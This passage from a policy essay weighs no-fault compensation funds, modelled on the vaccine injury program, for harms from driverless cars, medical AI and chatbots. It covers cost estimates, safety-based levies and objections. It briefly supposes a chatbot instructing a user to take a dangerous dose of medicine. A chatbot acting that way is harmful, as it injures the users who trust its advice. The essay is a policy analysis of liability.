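The scheme would also have to cover injuries and administration. Pearl puts road injuries at 2.4 million a year, with an average cost of $7,000 for the mildest 97%. Suppose driverless cars cut injuries by 80%, the same percentage as deaths, and each injury in the most serious 3% costs $1 million. For administration, Abraham and Rabin cite a study's estimate that processing and legal costs would take 26% of spending under a no-fault system for car accidents, compared with 33% under ordinary lawsuits. The table uses 26%.

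| Item | Cost per year | Cents per mile |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths | $16.0 billion | 0.50 |
| Serious injuries | $14.4 billion | 0.45 |
| Mild and moderate injuries | $3.3 billion | 0.10 |
| Administration and lawyers | $11.8 billion | 0.37 |
| Total | $45.5 billion | 1.42 |

That is about 14 cents for a ten-mile taxi ride, or $170 a year for a car driven 12,000 miles. The serious-injury figure is the least certain, because lifelong care for a young person with a brain injury can cost many times $1 million.

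The levy should depend on each company's safety record. At $2 million a death, the part that covers deaths would be 2.5 cents a mile divided by the company's safety multiple. A company with a multiple of 5 would pay 0.5 cents, and one with a multiple of 10 would pay 0.25 cents. Cars with human drivers would owe 2.5 cents on the same basis, but a fund only for driverless cars would charge them nothing. A Cato Institute article proposes making manufacturers liable for accidents in all cars, which would remove this disadvantage for the safer driverless cars.

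A fund would have trouble starting small. At 4 million miles a week, Waymo would pay only about $1 million a year toward deaths, and a single death would cost twice that. We would expect about one death every two years, which is too few to judge the company's record. The fund would therefore need its own reserves or insurance, and would have to base the levy mainly on injury claims. Britain's system avoids this problem because its insurers already cover millions of ordinary cars.

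### How close is the match with vaccines?

| Feature of the vaccine program | Driverless cars | Medical AI | Chatbots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measurable collective benefit | Yes, for injuries | For some uses | Not for suicide |
| Short list of recognized injuries | Unnecessary, since any crash injury can count | No | No |
| Established causation | Usually | Often uncertain | Rarely |
| Few makers | Yes | No | A few large ones, but many apps |
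| Official approval before sale | In some places | Often | No |
| Government recommends use | No | Rarely | No |

In practical terms, driverless cars are well suited to a similar compensation scheme. The vaccine program needs its list because a vaccine injury often looks like an ordinary illness. The cause of a broken leg after a crash is rarely in doubt, and the car's cameras usually show what happened.

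Medical AI has some measured benefits. In a Swedish trial with more than 100,000 women, Hernström and colleagues (2025) found that AI-supported screening detected 29% more breast cancers than standard screening. But a patient whose cancer the software misses was already ill and might have died anyway. Suppose a late diagnosis lowers the chance of survival from 80% to 60%. Of 100 such patients, 40 would die, but only 20 of them because of the delay. A fund could pay all 40 families, much as the vaccine program pays some people whom the vaccine didn't injure, but it would need reliable survival figures for each disease.

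Hundreds of companies make medical AI, and a doctor usually makes the final decision. Adding AI errors to a general scheme for medical injuries, like Sweden's or New Zealand's, would probably be simpler than creating a separate fund. With a separate fund, patients and hospitals would have to argue over whether the doctor or the software was responsible before anyone knew which scheme should pay.

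Chatbots are the worst fit for a compensation scheme. Roughly 72,000 ChatGPT users would be expected to die by suicide each year even if the chatbot had no effect. Paying $250,000 for each death would cost $18 billion a year, and most of the money could go to families whose relatives the chatbot had not harmed. Limiting payments to the families of users who had discussed suicide with it would cut the cost but still not show that the chatbot caused the deaths. A scheme might work for a narrower group of injuries, such as those caused by following a chatbot's recorded instruction to take a dangerous dose of medicine.

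AI agents would be even harder to cover with one list. ARI's *AI Liability Report* (2025) includes web search, software engineering, tutoring and shopping among their uses, and each could cause a different kind of harm.

None of the three technologies matches vaccines on the last point. Governments urge parents to vaccinate their children partly to protect other people, which is a strong reason for society to look after a child injured by a vaccine. No government asks pedestrians to accept driverless taxis for the common good. Injured pedestrians still have a good claim to compensation, perhaps a better one because they never agreed to the risk, but the companies should pay it rather than taxpayers.

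The vaccine program also helped keep suppliers in the market, but AI companies don't need that help yet. Tesla and Waymo have kept expanding while facing claims. *Overhyping Mass Torts for Autonomous Vehicles* (Johnson, 2021) argues that Congress has no good reason to replace lawsuits over driverless cars with a fund, and the companies' growth since then supports that argument. The case for a fund now rests more on paying victims quickly than on rescuing the industry.

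### Objections and replies

Critics of compensation funds worry that companies will take less care if they can't be sued. Abraham and Rabin reply that their fund would make manufacturers pay for more injuries than lawsuits do, including those that no current design could have prevented. But this encourages care only if each company's levy depends on its own injury record. If ten equal companies shared the cost by market share, a company that prevented a death would get only a tenth of the saving. A flat levy of this kind can last for decades, as the American vaccine tax has.

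Low payments also weaken manufacturers' incentive to prevent deaths. In the earlier example, a software change costing $2 billion a year would prevent 500 deaths. If the levy were $2 million a death, the change would save manufacturers only $1 billion, so they would have no financial reason to make it unless it also prevented many injuries. At $10 million a death, it would save them $5 billion. A fund could charge companies the higher amount, pay families $2 million and spend the rest on road safety, though families might reasonably ask why they shouldn't get all of it.

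Low awards are a problem in themselves. Abraham and Rabin's plan would pay $1 million for a death, far below the $59 million in compensation that the jury set for Naibel Benavides's parents. But few families win close to that much, especially from human drivers. The plan would adjust the wage limit for inflation and let car buyers purchase extra cover, up to perhaps $10 million. A pedestrian without a car could buy the extra cover from the fund, but few would think to.

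Fewer internal documents would also become public under a fund, because a fund that pays without investigating defects has no need for records like the Autopilot logs in the Benavides case. Pearl's data-sharing requirement would give the information to NHTSA, and Totaro and Raso leave open how much of it the public should see. The fund could publish the software version and cause of every serious crash. That would reveal patterns sooner than occasional trials do, though probably not what executives knew about a fault.

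Some people will think that a fund lets companies buy the right to harm others. It would seem less like this if regulators could still recall cars, suspend permits and bring charges, as Totaro and Raso intend. Families should also get a written explanation of what went wrong, since they can't learn from a payment alone whether the company could have prevented the death.

Keeping lawsuits for reckless conduct partly answers each objection. Under Abraham and Rabin's plan, a family would collect its ordinary losses from the fund and could then sue for punitive damages. If a company knew its cars repeatedly drove into closed lanes but kept them on the freeway, a jury could hear the case and the family's lawyers could demand internal documents. Claims over ordinary software mistakes would go only to the fund.

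The exception would leave companies with much of the risk they most want to avoid, since most of the Benavides judgment was punitive damages. Congress could narrow the exception to willful misconduct, as it did for emergency vaccines, but then hardly anyone could sue. A better compromise would allow claims against companies that knowingly ignored a serious danger, and cap the award. Families would also need access to the fund's crash records before suing, because they would have to show what the company knew.
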